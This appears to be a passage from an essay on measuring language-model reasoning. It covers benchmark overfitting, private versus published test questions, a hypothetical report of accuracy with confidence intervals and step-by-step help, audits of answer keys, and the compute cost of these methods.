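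New questions can reveal overfitting. Bean and colleagues cite a fresh set of GSM8K-style problems on which scores fell significantly, probably because training data had included the originals. Hosseini and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did about as well when the numbers were changed. Changing only the numbers may be too mild a check, or overfitting may vary between models. There is less evidence that new questions prevent overfitting. A model can also learn the pattern a question generator follows, as GPT-3 did when it mastered multiplication at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones. A generated test should therefore include lengths or combinations that are unlikely to have been in training.

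Outsiders can't check private questions for grading faults like those in OracleLadder. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample large enough to audit, keep the rest private, and write a second decomposition for some problems. If a model improves only with the published decomposition, the gain probably comes from familiarity with the test rather than better reasoning.

### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator tests a hypothetical model on new word problems that each need three operations. The model gets eight attempts at each problem and eight at each of the three operations posed separately. The report could look like this, with approximate 95% intervals.

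| Measurement | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single attempts | 70% | 65–75% |
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 85% | 80–90% |
| Problems solved in all eight attempts | 45% | 38–52% |
| Problems solved in all of four reworded versions, one attempt each | 48% | 41–55% |
| Problems with every part right alone in at least seven of eight attempts | 80% | 74–86% |
| Accuracy on the whole for those problems | 80% | 75–85% |

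*Settings.* Thinking mode, a limit of 16,000 tokens, no tools and the same prompt throughout. 2% of outputs reached the limit.

A fair report states the least help the model needed to solve each problem. The model failed 30 of the 200 problems on every initial attempt without help. It solved 12 of these when given a plan and another 8 when also given intermediate answers, but it still failed the other 10. With eight more attempts and no help, it solved 5 of the 30.

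*Grading.* Two readers found wrong reference answers in six of the original 206 problems and removed those problems, which raised accuracy from 68% to 70%. They also read 100 answers marked right and found an invalid step in five of them.

Each of the first three rows supports a different claim. The model can solve most of the problems at least occasionally, but a user who needs the right answer every time can rely on it for fewer than half. With a plan, the share solved at least once rises from 85% to 91%. The plan probably accounts for only about half of that rise, since more attempts alone would have solved some of the same problems.

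The last two rows need a further check before the failures can be attributed to composition. If the model got each of three parts right only seven times out of eight, the product baseline would be 67%, below the 80% it achieved on the whole problems. If it averaged 98% on those parts, the baseline would be 94%, and the 14-point gap would be evidence of a real difficulty with the whole. Even so, the difficulty is mostly one of reliability. Of the 10 problems the model failed despite all help, only 4 were ones where it got every part right separately, so persistent composition failures make up about 2% of the problems, with an interval of roughly 1% to 5%.

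The intervals treat the 200 problems as the sample, not the 1,600 attempts. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, and counting them as independent would shrink the margin on the 70% from about 5 points to about 2. More attempts do help show how hard each problem is for the model. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) split Qwen3-8B's 50 answers to each question into two random halves. The order of difficulty was much the same in both halves on all six benchmarks, with correlations of at least 0.85. Eight attempts per problem will give a rougher estimate of difficulty.

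The readers check right answers as well as wrong ones because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. A program can do part of this checking where it can prove the correct answer. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used such a program to check a planning benchmark's answer key, and proved that a condition listed as unnecessary was necessary. The researchers also registered the design of their oracle-help tests before running them, so they could not choose the comparisons after seeing the results.

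### What final accuracy is for, and what the rest costs

Final accuracy remains the best measure of whether a system gets a job done under stated conditions. It doesn't depend on how anyone decomposes the task, so a model that finds a different valid route gets full credit. Measuring it takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. It also works well for broad comparisons, a use supported by Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks of different capabilities tend to rank models in a similar order.

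The invented report would take about 7,900 model runs, compared with 200 for one attempt at each problem. Testing the parts accounts for 4,800 of those runs, though they are short. Someone also has to write 200 plans, 600 separate questions and the reworded versions, and two people have to read the solutions. OracleLadder's three levels of help, with eight attempts each, require 8,496 runs per model before any milestone test. Collecting final scores on a large scale also takes a lot of computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 data-centre chips to collect theirs.

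An evaluator can save money by offering help only on problems the model has already failed, as An and colleagues do, but must spend some of the savings on retesting the model on those problems without help.
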